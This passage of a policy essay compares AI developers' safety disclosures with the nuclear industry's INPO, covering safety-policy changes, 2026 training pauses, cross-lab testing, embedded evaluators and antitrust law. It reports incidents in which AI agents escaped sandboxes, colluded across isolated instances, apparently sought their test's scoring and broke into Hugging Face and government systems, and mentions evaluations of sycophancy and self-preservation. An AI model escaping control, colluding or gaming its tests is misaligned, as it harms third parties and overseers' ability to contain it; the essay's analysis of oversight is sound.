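Developers' safety policies reflect their fear of falling behind. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangers the company tests for and the safeguards it requires, has allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and make sure that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

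Anthropic made a sharper change in February 2026, when the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the commitment to stop training more capable models if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would now hold back only if it had a significant lead over its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. The policy separately lists the stronger measures that Anthropic thinks the whole industry should take.

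These clauses give safety information a use it never had among nuclear utilities. A developer that admits its safeguards are weak may give its rivals a reason to weaken theirs. Secrecy is also risky. OpenAI cannot tell whether a rival's safeguards are comparable without knowing what they are, so it might relax its rules by mistake.

Anthropic repeated the concern to investors in October. In its IPO filing, it warned that other developers might not adopt similar safety measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It also warned that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that the company was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down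 unless the rest of the industry did too.

The same filing contains evidence for a common fate. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, from Boston 25 News, quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation, bring sweeping regulation and hurt its own business. In effect, this means that Anthropic's spillover loss, D, is positive for serious incidents. Companies list almost every conceivable danger in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is little evidence of how large Anthropic thinks the loss would be. It does suggest that Anthropic's lawyers thought a rival's disaster could hurt the company as well as help it.

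### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI nevertheless accepted several delays in 2026, despite the clause in its framework and a strong competitor.

| When | What OpenAI delayed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| August | Some of its frontier training, for about two weeks | An unreleased model had escaped from its sandbox, the isolated system meant to contain it |
| Late September to October 1 | Training of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited access to the internet |
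| Late September to November | An update to its leading model, Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra did not stay reliably within its instructions |

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had also moved resources towards safety during the August pause. In the second pause, OpenAI cut its models off from the internet and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it had fixed before training resumed.

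The training pauses were short even for a market in which a leading model typically stays on top for seven weeks. The September incident happened on the 20th, so training stopped for eleven days at most, less than a quarter of that time. The delay to Astra was longer, roughly the length of a typical lead. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 and brought out GPT-6.2 nearly two months after announcing its decision.

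OpenAI was under unusual pressure to hold back GPT-6.1. In July its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Carrying on without changes could have led to lawsuits or new regulation. A developer that discovered a danger nobody outside had noticed would have less reason to wait. The fault in GPT-6.1 might also have lost OpenAI customers, so holding the model back may have helped its business as well as safety.

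It is hard to say what the wait cost OpenAI. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of both September and November, nearly 20 per cent below its internal forecast. Freedom Bunker put that forecast at about $62 billion, which makes the shortfall worth about $230 million for every week it lasts. The Journal's sources attributed the shortfall to a cool reception for GPT-6.2, not to its late release. But OpenAI had been competing for customers in a market where the two leaders together were adding more than $2 billion of annualised revenue a week for much of the year. It also released GPT-6.2 only days before Anthropic's shares began trading. The shares rose 17 per cent on the first day, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* (2026), leaving Anthropic worth $1.8 trillion, about 50 per cent more than investors were then offering to pay for OpenAI.

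## What AI developers have disclosed about safety since 2023

The argument against INPO as a model predicts that frontier AI developers will tell one another little about their safety problems, because they compete on secret methods and speed. Since 2023 they have disclosed more than that, some of it to rivals and much of it to the public. Sorted by kind, recipient and delay, the main disclosures are:

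| Disclosure | Kind of information | Who received it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum exchange, from March 2025 | Hazard warnings, some safeguard methods | The Forum's six member companies | Not public |
| Exchange about the copying of models, 2026 | Warnings about customers who copy models | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Not public |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests of each other's models, 2025 | Hazard warnings that customers could read as ratings | The company tested, then the public | Up to about three months |
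| Safety research | Safeguard methods | The public | Often months |
| System cards, the reports that developers publish on a new model's tests and safeguards | Hazard warnings, outlines of safeguards | The public | Usually none, sometimes weeks |
| Accounts of the 2026 incidents | Incident reports | Victims, governments and the public | From days to more than three months |

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

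Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. On March 28, 2025, the Forum announced that all six had signed a voluntary agreement to share information about dangers specific to the most advanced models. The companies' experts and lawyers had spent about a year settling its scope and legal protections, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. During that time the Forum also tried informal briefings, such as alerting researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several ways of getting around models' safeguards.

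The agreement covers three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws that let someone defeat a model's safeguards, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer what it should refuse) or tampering with its training data.
- **Threats:** people who try to break into or manipulate models, and the signs by which other companies can recognise them.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human control.

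All three are hazard warnings. The agreement has no separate category for accidents and near misses, which make up most of what INPO circulates. A model that escaped from a test would probably count as a capability of concern, but an engineer's mistake in setting up the test doesn't clearly fit any of the three categories. In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* recommended voluntary channels for near misses too minor to report to a government, but the Forum's own channel covers a near miss only if it reveals one of the three dangers.

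Forum members share information through a private channel open only to members. They may use it for nine purposes, including testing models, improving safeguards and planning how to respond to incidents. INPO also restricts how its members use shared information, but the Forum's rule is harder to police because one permitted purpose is to create training data that corrects known gaps in a model's safety. A model that recognises dangerous requests more accurately also refuses fewer harmless ones, so customers would prefer it. The company that supplied the information could not see how its rivals used it in training.

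The Frontier Model Forum has published two short accounts of the results. Its *Progress Update* of February 2026 said that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols". The last item suggests that they share some safeguard methods as well as warnings. The update also said that members had used the exchange to develop guidance and test questions for prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The brief from May adds that shared information had led to concrete improvements at member companies.

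Neither account gives the number of warnings members sent, names the companies that sent them or describes the improvements. The online forum comment *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone enforces it. The record therefore shows that rivals exchange hazard warnings, but not how many. A company could fit the Forum's description by contributing one trivial jailbreak a year and reading everything the others sent.

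The Forum acknowledges in its brief that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear it will expose them to a competitive disadvantage, a regulatory penalty or legal liability. Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, concentrated on the legal fears when he testified to Congress in June. He asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, and on when the government might have to publish what they tell it (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Competition also contributes to the antitrust problem. Utilities in separate territories had few customers to compete for, so a meeting of their chief executives looked less suspicious.

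Unlike INPO, the exchange leaves out part of the industry, because neither xAI nor the Chinese developers belong to the Forum. The Forum said in February that it planned to pilot sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. It still had six members in June.

### Warnings about copied models

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the Forum to share information about distillation, in which a company trains its model on the output of another company's model. The three wanted to identify and stop customers who did this in breach of their terms. OpenAI confirmed its part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, according to the Hindustan Times version of the report, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. In February Anthropic had accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot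 and MiniMax, of copying its models without permission. A person familiar with American officials' estimates said such copying cost US developers billions of dollars in profit each year.

The companies give a safety reason for this work. Meserole told Congress that copying transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards, so a criminal might get help from the copy that the original would refuse to give. The companies also have a commercial reason. If Google's model is copied and sold cheaply, OpenAI and Anthropic lose customers to the copy too. Each company therefore suffers a spillover loss when a rival fails to protect its model (D is positive in the sharing condition), even if nobody misuses the copy.

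This exchange reveals no production methods and is meant to keep them from outsiders, so it is weak evidence that developers will tell rivals about failures that outsiders did not cause. Even this sharing was limited, because the companies were unsure what antitrust law allowed.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic did something closer to an INPO inspection when each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models. Both published the results on August 27. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* lists the models as OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The companies ran the tests through an application programming interface (API), the connection that customers' software uses to send questions to a model. Both relaxed some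 of the external safeguards that normally screen requests and answers, so that the testers could see how the models themselves behaved.

Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's half of the exercise in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Anthropic tested in simulated situations whether OpenAI's models were sycophantic (told users what they wanted to hear), tried to preserve themselves, helped people do harm or could undermine safety tests. Overall, o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to cooperate with misuse, and every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree.

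OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were good at putting their developer's instructions ahead of a user's conflicting ones, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of questions designed to provoke invented facts. OpenAI's models answered more of these questions and got more wrong.

These results could have lost both companies customers. VentureBeat presented them as useful to firms choosing between models, and companies rarely publish evidence that a competitor's product behaves at least as well as their own. Their publication counts against the strongest version of the prediction, that competitors conceal anything a customer might hold against them.

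The companies took only a limited risk, though. Both had released newer models by the time they published, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had improved on some of the weaknesses. The tests also covered only models already on sale, so they revealed nothing about either company's next product. Neither company had to show the other how it trained its models or what had gone wrong inside its laboratories. INPO's inspectors, by contrast, watch a plant's staff at work and read its internal records.

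Rivalry disrupted other dealings between the two companies that summer. Wired reported on August 1 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI's engineers had used Anthropic's coding tools in breach of its terms. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests and performance comparisons. A company can evidently use contract terms to allow safety testing while barring other uses, even though both rely on the same API.

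The 2025 exercise seems to be the only one whose results the two companies have published. On September 21, 2026, The Information reported that they and their lawyers had worked earlier that year on a binding agreement to test each other's models again. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models and would have promised not to keep the other's data. Reports differ on whether the talks have ended. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* and Rai's (2026) *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* describe them as still under way. The Korean broadcaster SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진* describes them as past and cites a source who did not know whether the companies had concluded the deal before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Both companies declined to comment.

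The draft agreement for OpenAI and Anthropic to stress-test each other's models excluded unreleased ones, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. An unreleased OpenAI model took part in the Hugging Face attack, so even a signed agreement would not have let Anthropic examine that model before the attack. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, proposed in September that rivals should test one another's models before release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, preferred to bring in independent evaluators, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested. Amodei has also worried that cooperation between leading developers could break antitrust law. He called for developers to coordinate on slowing down, and Altman and Musk agreed. On September 20, paying subscribers filed an antitrust lawsuit over this.

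### Safety research and system cards

Developers have published some of their safeguard methods. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a program that automatically tests models for deception and other unwanted behaviour. The same month OpenAI released two models that other companies can use to screen messages against their own safety rules. In July 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published the paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which urged developers to keep models' written reasoning legible so that people can watch it for signs of misbehaviour.

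Competition has still restricted what some of them publish. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on strategically important papers about generative AI. Current and former employees said the company had become more reluctant to publish findings that rivals could exploit or that made its Gemini models look bad by comparison. These reasons correspond to the fear of copying (m in the sharing condition) and the fear of losing customers (c). The fear of losing customers applies to safety research even when it contains nothing worth copying.

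The evidence on system cards is mixed. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models, from training data to risks. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in December 2025. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the 2025 edition, which used different questions and added companies that disclosed little, such as xAI. The index also covers many topics unrelated to safety.

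The amount of safety information published with new models varied widely. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short safety report about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May, was more than 100 pages long. Anthropic's testers later found GPT-4.1 and one other model too willing to help with misuse, so a competitor made public some of the safety information that OpenAI had not.

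Since then some developers have reported dangerous capabilities in detail. Meserole cites Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reported that the model was the first to complete every task in a well-known set of cybersecurity tests. Publishing such a result warns other developers and governments about what models can do. A developer can also have a commercial reason to publish it, because it advertises the model to anyone who wants to find flaws in their own software. California has required large developers to publish safety information since January 2026, so later reports are weaker evidence of what they would choose to disclose.

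### The incidents of 2026

Incident reports are a harder test of the prediction, because companies don't gain customers by announcing that their models have broken into other people's computers. Four of the largest developers still acknowledged in 2026 that their models had escaped from controls.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | When the public learned of it | Who spoke first |
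|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 16 | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | By July 30 | July 30 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June | August | September 23 | Australia's prime minister |
| OpenAI agents probe US government sites | Summer | By September 25 | By September 25 | OpenAI |
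| OpenAI research model gains limited internet access | September 20 | September 20 | By September 25 | OpenAI |
| Containment failures at Meta and Google | By September | By September | By September | Unclear |

According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI may therefore have had nothing to hide at the time of the announcement. It acknowledged its part in July and published the report on August 26, more than five weeks after its discovery. On the same day METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its own account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), which it had worked on with Redwood Research.

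METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test was being scored. INPO would want every operator to learn from a failure like this. Another developer that runs large numbers of agents can check whether its own are isolated without knowing how OpenAI trained its agents.

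Anthropic's disclosure looks more voluntary, because no victim appears to have disclosed the breaches first. On July 30 it said that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). It disclosed a fourth incident on September 9 (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, September 2026).

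Meta and Google later said that their AI had hacked other organisations, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's summary, more cautiously reports that models from Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all broken out of test environments and, in some cases, reached live systems.

The order of these announcements has at least two possible explanations. OpenAI's report may have prompted the other developers to search their own records for similar failures, as INPO reports are meant to prompt nuclear utilities to do. Or the others may already have known of their failures and found them easier to admit after OpenAI had disclosed its own. A customer who wants a developer with no such incidents has fewer alternatives after four have disclosed them, so each disclosure reduces the business that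 the next developer risks losing. The companies' motives are mostly unknown, and both explanations could be partly true.

In June, an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare portal, which publishes statistics from Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August, the same month it published its detailed report on Hugging Face, but did not tell the Australian government until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public on September 23, at least three weeks after OpenAI learned of it. The government called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

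Fear of competitors is a poor explanation for that delay, because OpenAI could have told the government privately without telling Anthropic or Google. OpenAI may have needed time to establish what had happened, or feared the legal consequences of reporting an intrusion into a government system, and a monopoly would have had the same reasons to hesitate.

Days after Albanese spoke, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also probed US government websites during the summer, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026). OpenAI also reported the September 20 incident within five days, much faster than in the Medicare case. But by then governments and journalists were watching the company closely, and it could expect a second late admission to be received badly.

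These cases are only a small part of what happened. Fladgate cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents had exceeded the bounds that independent evaluators considered acceptable. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The two counts differ so much that they must use different definitions, and California has not proved its allegation. By either count, the public has a full account of very few incidents.

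The published cases are also unlikely to be typical. Most involve an outside organisation that could have discovered the intrusion and announced it, as Hugging Face did. In the worked example, a competitor that gets no lessons in return withholds its incident report because customers might leave. Once a victim has announced the incident, those customers already know about it, so the only remaining drawback of a fuller explanation is legal exposure, valued at 0.5, against a benefit of 1. The example therefore predicts detailed reports on incidents that are already public and silence about the rest. Anthropic's disclosure of July 30 fits this prediction less well than the other cases do, unless Anthropic expected the victims to disclose the intrusions themselves.

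### Publication compared with INPO's exchange

A published report reaches rivals, but whoever writes it must also consider customers, journalists and opposing lawyers. INPO avoids this problem by keeping its reports private and anonymous, and its inspectors then check whether nuclear plants have acted on them. AI has no equivalent inspectors, so although Anthropic and Google can read METR's account of the Hugging Face attack, nobody will visit them to check whether their agents are isolated. In October Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small international pilot for reporting AI incidents because the lessons "should not be confined to one country or one company".

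INPO's members also see one another's performance grades, and their engineers inspect one another's plants. AI developers do neither, and the closest they have come is letting independent evaluators work inside their companies. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on what each is studying, they can examine unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the engineers responsible. Anthropic's first such evaluator is Faculty, a specialist business within the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for this work and that Accenture is also Anthropic's business partner.

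This access goes far beyond the API connection that OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other in 2025. Developers will evidently show a third party much that they will not show a competitor, as one would expect from step 4 of the argument against INPO.

The negotiations over these evaluators are the most direct evidence in the record that competition makes developers secretive about safety. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report from October, OpenAI and Anthropic worried that evaluators might carry proprietary information to rivals. The precautions under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. INPO, by contrast, borrows engineers from one utility to inspect another.

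Reuters' sources also said that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, at least until early October. One person who knew of earlier dealings said that what a developer considers a trade secret can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. Anthropic disputed the description, saying that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods and conclusions and decided what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it sought only the removal of confidential information, not approval over whole reports, and that evaluators could tell readers whether it had made major redactions.

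## Arrangements that lower the cost of sharing among competitors

A monopoly utility could describe its mistakes to other utilities without the risk that they would use the information to take its customers. AI developers lack that protection, but other arrangements might lower some of the same costs. In the sharing condition, a firm discloses if R + p × D is greater than m + c + x, where m is the profit lost to copying, c is the profit lost when customers leave, and x is the expected legal cost. Limiting the exchange to incidents and hazards lowers m. An intermediary that hides who sent a report lowers c, and antitrust clearance lowers x. A legal duty to report also lowers c, because rivals must report too, and it adds a penalty for not reporting.

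### Anonymity among five companies

INPO and the airlines' intermediaries remove names from reports before passing them on, which protects the source only if many others could have sent the report. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on an OpenAI proposal of the same name, Khan (2026) puts the number of frontier AI developers at roughly five.

Suppose an anonymous report contains three details that outsiders can check, such as the kind of test a model was taking, the cloud service it ran on and whether its developer was about to release it. If each detail independently fits half of all companies, any company other than the source has a 1 in 8 chance of fitting all three. With five developers, the chance that none of the other four fits is (7/8)⁴, or 59 per cent, and in that case the report identifies its source. The table compares this figure with those for the 66 nuclear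 sites of 2011 and the 45 airlines that shared data in 2020.

| | Nuclear sites | Airlines | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible sources | 66 | 45 | 5 |
| Others that fit three details, on average | 8.1 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that three details identify the source | 0.02% | 0.3% | 59% |
| Chance that five details identify the source | 13% | 25% | 88% |

A rival can identify the source more easily than an outsider can, because it knows that it did not send the report. With three details and five developers, its chance of identifying the source is 67 per cent.

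In the earlier worked example, a competitor that gets no lessons in return would gain $1 million by sharing an incident report but lose $1 million from departing customers and $0.5 million from legal exposure, so it doesn't share. If customers leave only when someone identifies the source, anonymity among 45 companies cuts the total cost to about $0.5 million, and the firm shares. Anonymity among five companies cuts the cost only to $1.09 million, so the firm still doesn't share. If the law also protected it completely from lawsuits and penalties over the report, the cost would fall to $0.59 million and the firm would share. With legal protection but no anonymity, the firm would break even.

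Real incidents are often easier to recognise than this. In July 2026, readers would have recognised the incident behind an anonymous account of agents breaking into a company that hosts AI models, because Hugging Face had announced the attack. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 95 per cent of the agents ran an internal research model, and few companies could run a thousand copies of such a model at once.

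American antitrust agencies once had a rule of thumb for when pooled data would not reveal their sources. In 1996 guidance for hospitals, they accepted exchanges of prices and wages if a third party collected the figures, the data were more than three months old, and each statistic drew on at least five contributors, with none accounting for more than a quarter of it. The agencies withdrew the guidance in 2023, and it never applied to accident reports. If the same rule were applied to AI, five developers would only just meet the minimum, and OpenAI and Anthropic are so large that a statistic weighted by revenue would probably exceed the one-quarter limit.

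An intermediary could wait until several developers had reported similar problems and then publish one general warning, but another developer could make the same mistake in the meantime. It could also admit more companies, such as cloud providers and businesses that run large numbers of AI agents. A report about a badly isolated agent could then have come from any of dozens of companies, although a report about training a frontier model would still have only a few possible sources.

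Rivals among the leading AI developers may guess who sent a report, just as the chief executives of INPO's member utilities know which plant earned which grade. An intermediary therefore has to rely mainly on confidentiality among members, since customers and courts need not see the report. This works only as long as no member gains much by leaking it.

### Inspectors on loan and evaluators from outside

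If AI developers lent one another inspectors, as utilities do through INPO, an Anthropic engineer visiting OpenAI would see its training methods as well as its weaknesses. A non-disclosure agreement could forbid the engineer to repeat what they had seen, but it could hardly stop them from steering Anthropic away from an approach they had seen OpenAI abandon.

Independent evaluators have no competing model that they could improve with what a developer shares. In September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged to place them inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give them "employee-like access." The two companies have since carried out these pledges to different extents.

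Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) says that the company cannot make all its safety information public, because some would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may require redactions, which the evaluators may dispute in public. METR, in the top tier, has the broadest access and publication rights similar to those of the middle tier.

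OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms below come from Reuters, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
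|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| What they can see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except model architecture, customer data and privileged legal material | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, one or more of them internal, with their raw reasoning, and selected tests |
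| What they can publish | Findings that Anthropic cannot veto, with narrow redactions | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | A report that Transluce controls, with redactions at OpenAI's request and nothing on internal-only models |

METR will also work at OpenAI, where it plans to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. According to ITPro, Goodfire's findings are meant mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

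Transluce writes that its access is not "employee-like". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses which of its staff Apollo may talk to and can withhold information to protect intellectual property. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports a complaint from Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators and their planned work but thought OpenAI was retreating from Altman's pledge.

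Competition explains some of these limits better than others. Fear of copying could explain Anthropic's refusal to show METR its model architecture. It explains a ban on reading staff messages less well, since an evaluator that sells no model has little use for a trade secret. OpenAI may also fear embarrassment or lawsuits, as a monopoly would. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Even if the two are wrong, their former colleagues may now hesitate to speak frankly with evaluators, and INPO's inspections rely on such conversations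 with staff.

The effort is approaching the scale of an INPO inspection. For the report on the Hugging Face attack, three researchers had six days on site, or at most 18 working days between them, and they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that made mistakes. Apollo's six people will have about 500 working days over four months. An INPO team of twenty puts in about the same if every member works on an inspection for the full five weeks, from preparation to write-up.

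Evaluators carry far fewer lessons between companies than INPO's borrowed engineers do. The rules under discussion are meant to stop evaluators from doing so, and OpenAI's programme includes protocols on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Transluce's full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, not to Anthropic. If Transluce discovers a dangerous weakness in a model that OpenAI uses only internally, other developers will learn of it only if OpenAI tells them.

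The evaluations could yield more by testing specific claims, as Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes. At OpenAI, for example, Apollo will test the claim that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's controls. If the claim proved false, Apollo could report this and describe the kind of incentive responsible without disclosing the training data. Rivals would learn what to look for in their own training, and OpenAI would reveal little that they could copy, though it might lose customers.

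METR now has people looking inside both leading developers, so it is well placed to notice failures they share. To warn others, it would need both companies' permission to pass on general lessons before publication, and funding that does not depend on pleasing them. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but a permanent program would need a funder, and INPO's members spend about $110 million a year on similar work. According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that no embedded evaluator should have other significant business with the developer it assesses. Accenture would not meet that standard because it is Anthropic's business partner.

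### What antitrust law allows

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, without examining their effects. They judge most exchanges of information under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. An exchange is most likely to be unlawful when it tells rivals about one another's future prices, output or product plans, because the rivals can then compete less aggressively without openly agreeing to do so.

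A warning that a certain prompt defeats models' safeguards reveals none of this. Each developer can fix its own model and keep competing. But if five developers agree to wait three months before releasing better models, customers lose both the models and the competition over them for that time. Lawyers could call that a restriction of output, which antitrust law exists chiefly to prevent.

Good intentions are a weak defence against antitrust charges. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional engineers' rule against competitive bidding, although the engineers argued that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. The Court held that an agreement cannot be justified on the ground that competition itself is harmful. Safety cooperation has also turned into collusion. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that European carmakers worked together on cleaner exhaust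 technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required, and that the European Commission fined them about $1 billion for this.

Some lawyers think a slowdown could be legal. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output in the long run. He also thinks the law would protect such an agreement as an ancillary restraint, which is a limit reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, thinks the companies should have proposed writing safety protocols together. Delayed releases would then have been a consequence of the project instead of its purpose.

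Companies have had little official guidance on what they may legally share with competitors. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. They asked for comments on new ones in February 2026 and were still preparing them in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In a joint comment, eleven states and the District of Columbia opposed exceptions for particular industries and listed information sharing among the practices that deserve special attention, as Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations* reports. States can bring their own antitrust cases, so companies with federal approval could still be sued by a state.

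A developer can ask the Justice Department whether it expects to challenge a specific plan. The department answers in business review letters, which it had resumed writing by August 2026, according to *What To Know As DOJ Antitrust Biz Review Letters Return* (Phelan, Folio and Worth, 2026). In September, Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division, said that any frontier developer with a concern could have a meeting.

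Woodward also alluded to a cybersecurity precedent. In 2014 the two agencies stated that companies were unlikely to break antitrust law by exchanging technical information about threats, such as signs of an attack and defences against it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* considers that statement a useful model for sharing vulnerabilities, malicious uses, incident reports or defensive techniques among AI developers, but not for agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases.

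The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 went further and exempted private exchanges of cyber-threat information from antitrust law. But the Act is temporary. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it in November and later extended it only to September 30, 2026, so by this autumn it again depended on renewal. Even if it were permanent, it would cover AI only in part. Its definitions probably cover signs that a criminal is using a model to attack computer networks, but they don't cover evidence that a model can help design a virus that infects people.

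The government and AI developers have proposed several arrangements since 2025. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a centre where operators of critical infrastructure would exchange warnings about threats to AI security. In June 2026 OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* asked for "legal certainty" that would let developers share threat intelligence, testing methods and lessons from incidents. In September Amodei wrote that the government would have to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together.

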